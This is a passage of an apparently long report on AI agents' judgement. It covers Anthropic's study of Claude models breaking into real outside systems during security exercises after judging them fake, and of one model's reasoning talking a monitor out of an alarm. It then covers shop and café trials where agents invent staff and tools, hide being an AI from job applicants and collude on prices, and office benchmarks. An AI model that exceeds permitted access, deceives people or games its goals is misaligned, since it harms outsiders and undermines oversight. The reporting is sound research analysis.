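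Reruns with edited evidence gave a clearer result for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record showing that the company was years old left the rate at 67%, which is unsurprising because the model already knew the company was real. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read from the system without tampering with it. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model's conduct depended on whether it had permission, and information about permission did change its behaviour.

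The early Opus 4.6 behaved more like Opus 4.7 than like Mythos 5. It never called its surroundings a simulation, but it assumed that the machines were part of the exercise and never questioned whether it had permission to enter them. It mentioned that the machines might belong to someone else in about 1% of its reasoning steps. Anthropic has not studied this case as closely, and considers it less worrying because of the model's attempts to quit.

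### How newer models behaved

By September Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It first tested them and several older models by restarting the recorded runs at decisive points. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. At the corresponding point in the research model's run, however, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. These reruns lasted a single turn and began with another model's mistakes, so they are a rough guide to what a model would do from the start.

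The investigators therefore built complete scenarios in which an AI auditor simulated everything outside the model being tested. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
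|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Good judgement did not rise with capability here. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, had found that Mythos 5 could do some software tasks that no public model had managed in METR's earlier tests. Yet Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate of severe harm. Mythos 5.1 did much better but still caused severe harm more often than Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate.

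The percentages mean little, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A simulation is also poorly suited to testing what a model does when it wrongly believes it is in one, because the belief is then correct. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its runs of this kind. In the rest, it believed that the computers were real but that the people were bots or actors.

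A model could also score better because it has recognised the test and is behaving well for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training has improved or because they are aware of being tested.

In another set of scenarios, the models had ordinary programming and data jobs instead of security tasks, but could not finish them without crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they were meant to work. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model here too, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 was worse, at 70%. Some models therefore try to get past obstacles even when nobody has told them to attack anything.

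### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single origin. It wrote 12 scenarios that brought out such reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, ran each five times per model, and had an AI grader score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. This suggests improvement, although choosing scenarios on which existing models did badly probably makes later models look better. The improvement also wasn't steady, since Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, did better than it, averaging about 2.4.

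The investigators then searched records of the models' reinforcement learning. Mild biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of attempts at a task. Most often, a model recognised a rule and then argued that breaking it was fine because the automatic tests wouldn't detect it. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% near the end. If training had consistently rewarded this habit, the rate should have risen.

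A rarer pattern looks more like the incidents. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the website or application was fake. In one episode, it noted that using a colleague's credit card without permission might be financial misuse, but used it anyway because this was a sandbox. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution wasn't available. The rate of this behavior also fell during training, but it was higher for Mythos 5 than for most other recent models.

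In these episodes the model was right that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that, because so many training tasks are simulated, models may learn to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. That assumption would be correct almost every time during training but could be disastrous afterwards. This is a plausible explanation of how a model could learn sensibly from an unusual environment and then behave without common sense elsewhere, but the low rates make it hard to tell how much these episodes contributed.

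The best causal evidence concerns training that Mythos 5 did not get. Anthropic had developed deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and another without them. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company feared at the time that the impossible tasks made models lazy, but it now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake.

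To check, the investigators continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks. On the biased-reasoning scale, the partly trained model had averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with the additional training averaged 2.8. All three have the same pretraining and size, so scale can't explain the difference. The comparison used 12 scenarios and an AI grader, and it measured reasoning in simulations, not conduct on the real internet. Still, it indicates that developers can teach a model to give up when it should, and that Mythos 5 had not learned this well enough just by becoming more capable.

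In a related experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which it was possible to cheat. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's incident, the model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models did. Rewarding models for succeeding by any means seems to make them more willing to use harmful ones, which supports Anthropic's view that faulty training tasks contributed to its own incidents.

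### Operational failure, misalignment or missing common sense

Some outside commentators think the model's state of mind is the wrong thing to look at. BTW Media argues that a safe test depends on whether the network keeps a model away from unauthorised systems, not on whether the model can infer that a system is real. The security experts quoted by Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, also concluded that organisations need stronger controls. This is sound advice for preventing a repetition, since none of the four intrusions would have happened if the internet connection had been closed. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that a test is sealed and solvable, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the set-up, which may be false.

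An open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why Mythos 5 carried on after the evidence had led it to say that those systems might be real. A locksmith who opens the wrong house because of a wrong address has made an honest mistake, but he can't say the same if he carries on after seeing family photographs that show the house is someone else's. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026) quotes The Register's remark that the latest incident would be a crime if a person had done it. The remark fairly conveys how serious the acts were, though a person's guilt would also usually depend on what he knew or chose to ignore.

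Anthropic's current diagnosis, misalignment, fits that behaviour better. There was no sign of the secret aims that the word can suggest. The models kept to the task they had been given, didn't coordinate with others and never hid what they had done. But they gave too much weight to finishing the task compared with the possibility of harming someone.

This can also be described as a lack of common sense. Mythos 5 had the relevant knowledge, since separate instances recognised most of the evidence as real. It could also recognise that the knowledge mattered, because it wrote at action 82 that an attack on the real repository would be unacceptable. It lacked the third part of common sense, which is letting such a fact stop it. Opus 4.7 seems to have failed earlier, by not considering who had given it permission. METR's June test found milder lapses of this kind in Mythos 5, which sometimes misread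 nuanced instructions in difficult tasks and prioritised information poorly.

A rough calculation shows how poor the judgement was even on the model's own figures. Let p be the chance that the systems are real, b the value of finding the flag in a simulation, and h the harm of attacking real ones. Going ahead makes sense only if

(1 − p)b > ph, or h/b < (1 − p)/p

If p is 5%, going ahead is justified only if the harm is less than 19 times as bad as the flag is good. If p is 1%, the limit is 99 times. A flag in a practice exercise is worth almost nothing, and breaking into a stranger's database is serious, so even a small chance of doing so should have made the model stop or ask.

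"Misalignment" and "missing common sense" may therefore be two names for much the same failure. They would be different failures if a model understood that stopping was sensible and didn't care, or if it cared but honestly failed to see the problem. Mythos 5 fits neither description neatly. It found reasons to go on while there was room for doubt, and stopped when there was none. The label makes little difference to the strong form of the claim, that scale brings sound judgement in action, because either way a very capable model stated the consideration that should have stopped it and then argued its way past it. Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' sizes, so the case is direct evidence about capability and only indirect evidence about scale.

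### How far the incidents generalise

The setting was unusual. Anthropic had asked the models to attack something and had turned off the safeguards used on its public models. In at least two cases, the model could no longer reach its target. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and reports that the security filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

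Such incidents also seem to be rare. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

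That is good evidence against many similar break-ins having gone undetected, but weaker evidence about how often models reason this way. The first scan looked for internet access, so it would have missed a model that behaved just as recklessly inside a closed system. The reviewer was a Claude model, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already persuaded one Claude-based monitor not to raise the alarm. The 481 million records don't give a rate either, because the relevant number is how many runs combined an open connection, an unclear boundary and a task with no proper solution. Anthropic hasn't published that number, and it may be quite small.

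Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were responsible. The company has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check its analysis, and has commissioned METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and covers records from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that working so closely with Anthropic raises questions about METR's independence.

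No findings from that investigation appear to be public as of early December 2026. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, so it is not a substitute for an independent examination of the records.

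## AI agents running shops and cafés

Since 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has put language models in charge of vending machines, then a shop and a café, where mistakes cost real money. Running a small shop is a much more ordinary job than the intrusions, in which the models had orders to break into something. A shopkeeper has to realise, for example, that nobody will pay for a drink that is free in the next fridge, and has to keep noticing such things for months without being prompted.

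### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the two companies had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. The programmer Simon Willison's post *Project Vend* includes part of its prompt. The prompt contained an instruction to make a profit, a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and advice against orders much larger than the machine could hold.

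Claudius could search the web, change prices and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help, but the emails reached no one outside the experiment. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without Claudius being told, acted as the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who talked to Claudius on the company's chat system.

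Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted, took up a suggestion to offer pre-orders, and refused requests for dangerous items. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, without checking what they cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

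In two cases, customers told Claudius a fact it had missed. One pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, but Claudius changed nothing. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic blames poor tools, weak memory and training that makes Claude too eager to please. Weak memory may well explain why the discounts returned, but it doesn't explain why Claudius did nothing about the Coke Zero.

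On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody named Sarah worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the TV family the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

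Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a fictitious meeting with security where it learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. It gave staff this explanation and went back to work.

The sequence looks like the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found in short answers. To defend the invented Sarah, Claudius claimed to have dealt with Andon Labs personally and signed a contract in person, which implied that it had a body and presumably wore clothes. The explanation that ended the episode was just as false, but it made the story consistent again by allowing Claudius to have said it was a person without being one. Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or how Claudius recovered, and concedes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive. The recovery is poor evidence of good judgement, because Claudius gave up its false claims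 only by accepting another false one.

### Better models or better procedures?

The business later recovered, according to Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (December 2025). It had expanded to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss. Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 3.7. The agent also had customer records, a browser for comparing prices, payment links that let it collect money before ordering, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

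These changes overlapped, and Anthropic doesn't report running the old model with the new tools or the new model without them, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. This is plausible because the losses on tungsten came from quoting a price without looking up the cost, and a much weaker model could avoid this mistake if shown the cost. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts. Some of the improvement had nothing to do with the agent, since staff grew tired of pressing it for deals and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made some of the cubes profitable.

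Other evidence suggests that the newer model didn't solve the problem by itself. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that started a "Happy Hour" when everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It had also begun to sell $50 of store credit for $1. A customer called Ben in the report asked to buy a thousand of these credits, and the agent offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When he asked it to correct the sum, it agreed that he was owed $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, so he got $49,000 of credit for nothing.

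Each reply follows from the one before, and the agent even corrected its arithmetic, but it never considered why a shop would sell money at a 98% discount. When someone eventually asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. According to the report, reminders about profit often had this effect. As with the car wash, the model could do the reasoning once somebody raised the question.

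Anthropic tried to supply such reminders automatically by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which may have offset much of what the shop saved on discounts. On some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

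Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of its chief executive, an agent called Cash. Cash was a poor check on Claudius because both agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed clothing and other custom goods, was more useful, apparently because it had a separate job.

Employees could still fool Claudius in the improved shop. One claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected to run the company. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment, then tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of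 onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. The onion contract was hardly a failure of common sense, as most shopkeepers have never heard of the law.

### Made-up tools and colleagues

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in total sales. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The *Safety Report* also includes conversations in which agents defended things they had invented.

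An agent running on GPT-5 told Axel, an Andon Labs employee, that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. No such script existed. When Axel asked for more detail, the agent described the browser and where the login details were stored. When he said he didn't believe it had this tool, it answered that he couldn't find the script because it ran on a separate server. He asked for the tool's name and inputs, and it gave a name and five inputs. He then threatened to replace the model or shut it down, and asked whether it was absolutely sure. The agent dropped the script "to avoid confusion", without admitting that it had never existed.

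A much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, told a customer that a dedicated team set its prices. When the customer asked for the team's names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no names to give and should not fabricate real ones. It then decided to "choose generic" and made up four people, each with a first name, surname and job title. It broke the rule it had just stated, much as some models in the SaliTrap study pointed out an impossibility and then did the task anyway.

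The stronger model, GPT-5, was as dishonest here as the weaker one, but its lie was harder to catch. Its story included a reason why nobody could check it, whereas a phone list would have shown that the pricing team didn't exist. Two conversations can't establish a trend, but they fit the finding that coherence is weak evidence of truth. Andon Labs says nearly all the deception it found was of this kind, with an agent making something up to please a customer.

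### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from fridges to a real shop. It took a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) says Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and watches the shop, Andon Market, through security cameras. Luna designed the brand, set the opening hours and found the staff, though Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

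Luna advertised the jobs online and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes making an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell them it was an AI, reasoning that saying so in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is probably true, but it is also a reason to tell them, since anyone who would be deterred would want to know.

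Luna stocked the shop with candles, board games and books about AI, and it ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

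A dismissal in August got the most attention. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded only with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

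The recommendation seems reasonable, and there is nothing wrong with being patient with staff. But even after 17 late arrivals, Luna did not check whether it had a rule about lateness. A person can also forget what a policy says, but would normally remember having written one.

Accounts differ on how much Luna runs the shop. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck. The Next Web objects that every important decision has followed a human prompt. A clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) said it was almost as if he ran the shop, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna keeps asking him to remove a loose coaster from the floor, but the object is a built-in electrical cover. Still, he called Luna a decent manager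 and praised its flexibility about time off.

By mid-September Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. At that rate the remaining money would last seven or eight months, although some of the spending must have been on setup. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found the shop empty. He had to phone Luna to order a can of Olipop soda, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

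### 120 eggs and no stove

The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Baristas made the coffee and took instructions from Mona over Slack. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers, and got a permit for outdoor seating. Many people would do these tedious jobs no better.

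Ordering food went worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

The order by itself may reflect ignorance more than bad judgement. Mona had never seen the kitchen, and most cafés have the equipment to boil eggs. But a human manager in the same position would probably have asked what equipment the kitchen had before buying ten dozen.

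The staff then told Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs. That supplied the missing fact, and Mona used it, suggesting the café's high-speed oven instead. As an answer to the problem the staff had stated, this makes sense, because the eggs need heat and the oven produces it. It fails because of another fact nobody had mentioned, which is that an egg heated quickly in its shell builds up steam and can burst. The staff had to supply that one as well. (If Mona had meant eggs broken into a dish, the idea would have been much less foolish.)

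At each stage, Mona dealt with the obstacle it had just been told about and kept trying to cook the eggs. It could have looked for the next obstacle, or considered whether the café needed these eggs at all, since it could return them or buy ready-boiled ones. Mona did the same with tomatoes. Fresh ones were spoiling too fast, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches, which solved the spoilage but would make the sandwiches wet.

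Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona over-ordered because the records of old orders had dropped out of its limited context. That could explain the 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. It doesn't explain the oven, because the staff had just told Mona what the problem was.

The agents' mistakes also caused trouble for people outside the experiment. Mona applied for the seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison argues that it is unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to the experiment, and wants a person to approve any message that affects outsiders.

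The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so there was still some hope of a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had not become profitable six months later, with fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. On many days, generating the model's text cost as much as the café's total sales, or more.

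The May figure is about $200 a day. To match that in November with fewer than ten purchases in a day, the café would have needed to average more than $20 per purchase, so sales have very probably fallen, perhaps because the first visitors came out of curiosity. Café visits are also seasonal, particularly where there are tables outside. A café with so few customers couldn't pay a human manager either, and the figures don't show whether a better manager would have attracted more.

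### What a single shop can show

These trials test agents under conditions that question sets hardly cover. Nobody tells the agent which facts matter, the consequences of its decisions appear weeks later, and events occur that no test designer would have thought to include. An agent that does well on questions with unstated constraints might still buy eggs without asking whether the café has a stove, because it hasn't been given a question that would prompt it to look for a constraint.

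Each venture is a single case with no human comparison. To find out whether a person would do better, Andon Labs would have to give a person the same fridge, budget and customers. New shops and cafés often lose money under human owners too, so a loss alone is weak evidence that an agent lacks common sense.

The stories are not a fair sample of the agents' decisions either. If Luna makes only 24 decisions a day, it makes about 3,600 in five months, and ten famous blunders would be less than 0.3% of the total. The true rate of mistakes must be higher, since nobody publishes every one, and a few bad decisions can cost more than thousands of good ones earn. The stories show that such mistakes happen, but we can't tell how often without a count of both good and bad decisions.

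Andon Labs benefits from the attention its AI-run shop attracts. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except marketing. The company's main business, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, is testing AI developers' models for safety before release, and vivid failures advertise the need for such testing. Since September 2026 it has also offered Pion, an agent that it says can run any company autonomously, so it has a reason to advertise successes too. Both businesses give it more reason to publicise striking events than uneventful months.

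The customers are unusual too. Andon Labs says that people try to trick its office machines several times a day at every site, and that it accepts some loss of realism in exchange for the free testing. When Anthropic lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded it to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot. Few corner shops have customers like these, although a business that anyone could cheat by typing a message would soon attract them. The Stockholm mistakes are better evidence in this respect, because the baristas who reported the eggs were trying to help.

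Finally, new models come out faster than a shop can produce results. Project Vend used three models in a year. Andon Market was still running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, when the newer Claude Opus 5 was competing in Andon Labs' simulations. A disappointing year at Andon Market is therefore weak evidence about the best models available at the end of that year.

### The same business in simulation

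Andon Labs can compare models more fairly in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business that every model runs under the same conditions. The original study, from early 2025, found that agents behaved erratically over long periods. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts* reports that they sometimes outperformed people and sometimes descended into conspiracy theories.

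In the best-known run, an agent decided that its business had failed and declared it closed. The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept charging the $2 daily fee. The agent concluded that someone was taking money from a closed business and reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. Some complaint would have been reasonable if the business had really closed. But the agent assumed that its announcement had closed the business, so it took each new charge as further evidence of theft rather than as evidence that the business was still open.

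Something similar happened with a real machine in 2025. An agent acting as chief executive needed people at Andon Labs to pay out refunds. When they hadn't answered after about half an hour, the agent described a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the end of its "empire" in its reasoning, and filled its task list with similar notes. A sensible employee would have told the customers that the refunds would be late. The *Safety Report* says that such dramatic language grows as models respond to their own and each other's messages, until in extreme cases they stop using their tools efficiently.

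In the current, harder version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Its score is its average final balance across five runs. Gemini 3 Pro kept searching or negotiating until it got a reasonable price, while some other models gave up and paid too much. GPT-5.1 did comparatively badly, possibly because it was too trusting.

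Newer models do make money. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year, nearly six times as much. The comparison is rough because the estimate is for a business without rival models and comes from Andon Labs' analysis, not from a person playing through a simulated year.

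Good results in the simulation have not led to a profitable café, perhaps because a simulation contains only the facts its designers put in. It can include a supplier who cheats, because the designers thought of that, but an egg can't burst in an oven unless someone has written a rule for it.

The August competition also showed that models may coordinate prices to earn more. They could email each other under false names, and they began coordinating after they learned that their machines would stand on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

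Both steps can raise profits. Suppose two machines sell a drink that costs them $1 and share 100 customers a day. If both charge $2.50, each sells 50 drinks and makes $75. If one drops its price to $2.40 and takes every customer, it makes $140 and the other makes nothing. Each therefore gains from an agreement on price, but gains more by breaking it while the other keeps to it. If a model's only stated goal is its balance, either step is consistent with that goal.

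Unlike in the Cybertruck sale, the model here understands the business well enough to exploit it. But price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal in the United States, and a sensible manager wouldn't take "make a profit" as permission to form a cartel. That limit is also an unstated constraint, and a model that ignores it can score higher on a benchmark that counts only money.

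## Delegated work and mishaps in ordinary use

People are more likely to give an agent one job at a time, such as filling in a spreadsheet or ordering groceries, than a whole business to run. Researchers have better figures for this kind of work because they can set many agents the same jobs and count how many each one finishes.

### Office jobs in 2024 and since

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), the simulated office in which an agent wrote plain text into a Word file, was an early attempt to do this. It set agents 175 tasks in an invented software company, where a language model played the coworkers they could question. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. In a later version of the study, the best agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed 30.3%.

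The agents often failed at jobs that people find easy. The Claude agent completed 30% of the programming tasks but none of the 15 administrative ones. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers concentrate on programming, which has plenty of public training data, while companies keep their paperwork private. But even if the agents failed for lack of practice, a person with common sense needs very little practice to collect some details from colleagues and put them in a spreadsheet.

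These results give some support to the idea that larger models do better. Llama 3.1 completed 1.7% of the tasks with 70 billion parameters and 7.4% with 405 billion. However, the newer Llama 3.3 completed 6.9% with 70 billion, so its developers' changes helped almost as much as making the model nearly six times larger. The comparison is rough because these percentages correspond to only 3, 13 and 12 tasks.

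Xu and colleagues name "lack of commonsense" as one cause of failure, alongside poor social skills, clumsy web browsing and self-deception. They give examples of each but no counts, and the categories overlap. For example, one agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and then treated the job as finished without contacting her. They class this as a failure of social skills, but it could just as well be a lack of common sense.

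The same could be said of their example of self-deception, in which an agent couldn't find the colleague it had to question, so it renamed another user. The model presumably knew that a new name doesn't turn one colleague into another. But it treated the missing name as the problem, when it needed information that only the right person had.

The scoring also gave an agent that sensibly gave up the same completion mark as one that kept going until it ran out of steps. GPT-4o took about 15 steps per task, while Gemini 2.0 Flash took 40 and sometimes went in circles. Xu and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o was better at giving up on tasks clearly beyond it, but this earned it no credit, and it ranked lower, completing 8.6% of tasks compared with Gemini's 11.4%.

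In 2024 a pop-up window that a person would close with one click could stop an agent. Agents have since become much better at using software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Freelance projects and why they fail

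*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project came with the original instructions, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. Half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

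An agent succeeds on a project if at least two of three human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. The judges therefore also enforce unwritten requirements, which makes the test relevant to common sense.

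In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

To find out what had gone wrong in the other 97.5% of projects, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written comments from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault. One piece of work could have several.

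| Fault | Share of the agents' work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | A child-like drawing made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes from one view to another |

None of these categories is "common sense". Poor quality is mostly a matter of skill, since an agent that can't draw well will produce a bad drawing however sensible it is. The other faults (incomplete, corrupted or inconsistent work) are harder to classify, but a client could notice many of them without any training. They affected between 35.7% of the agents' work, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 68.1% (35.7 + 17.6 + 14.8), if they never occurred together.

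A sensible freelancer would open a file and notice its faults before sending it. But Mazeika and colleagues observe that many agents couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. If an agent produces only eight seconds of video because its tools can't make more, it shows poor judgement only if it hands over the video as though the job were finished. The published percentages count faults in the work but don't record whether the agent admitted to them, so we can't work out from them what share of the failures concerned common sense.

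The breakdown is also a year old. Empty files are probably easier to eliminate than bad design, so the projects that Fable 5.2 still fails may have quite different faults.

The rise to 41.3% raises doubts about a prediction Marcus and Davis made soon after the simulated office study appeared. They predicted that agents would not work well until AI made major progress in common sense, which they said might require a completely different approach. The leading agents still run on language models, and they now do a good deal of paid work to a professional standard. Either these models have gained a lot of common sense without a change of approach, or the work needs less of it than Marcus and Davis supposed.

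The second possibility deserves some weight because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Mazeika and colleagues also checked that the instructions and files contained enough information to do the job. An agent in this test therefore never has to realise that it should ask a question, and it can't delete anything the client still needs.

### Fewer improper actions, more silence

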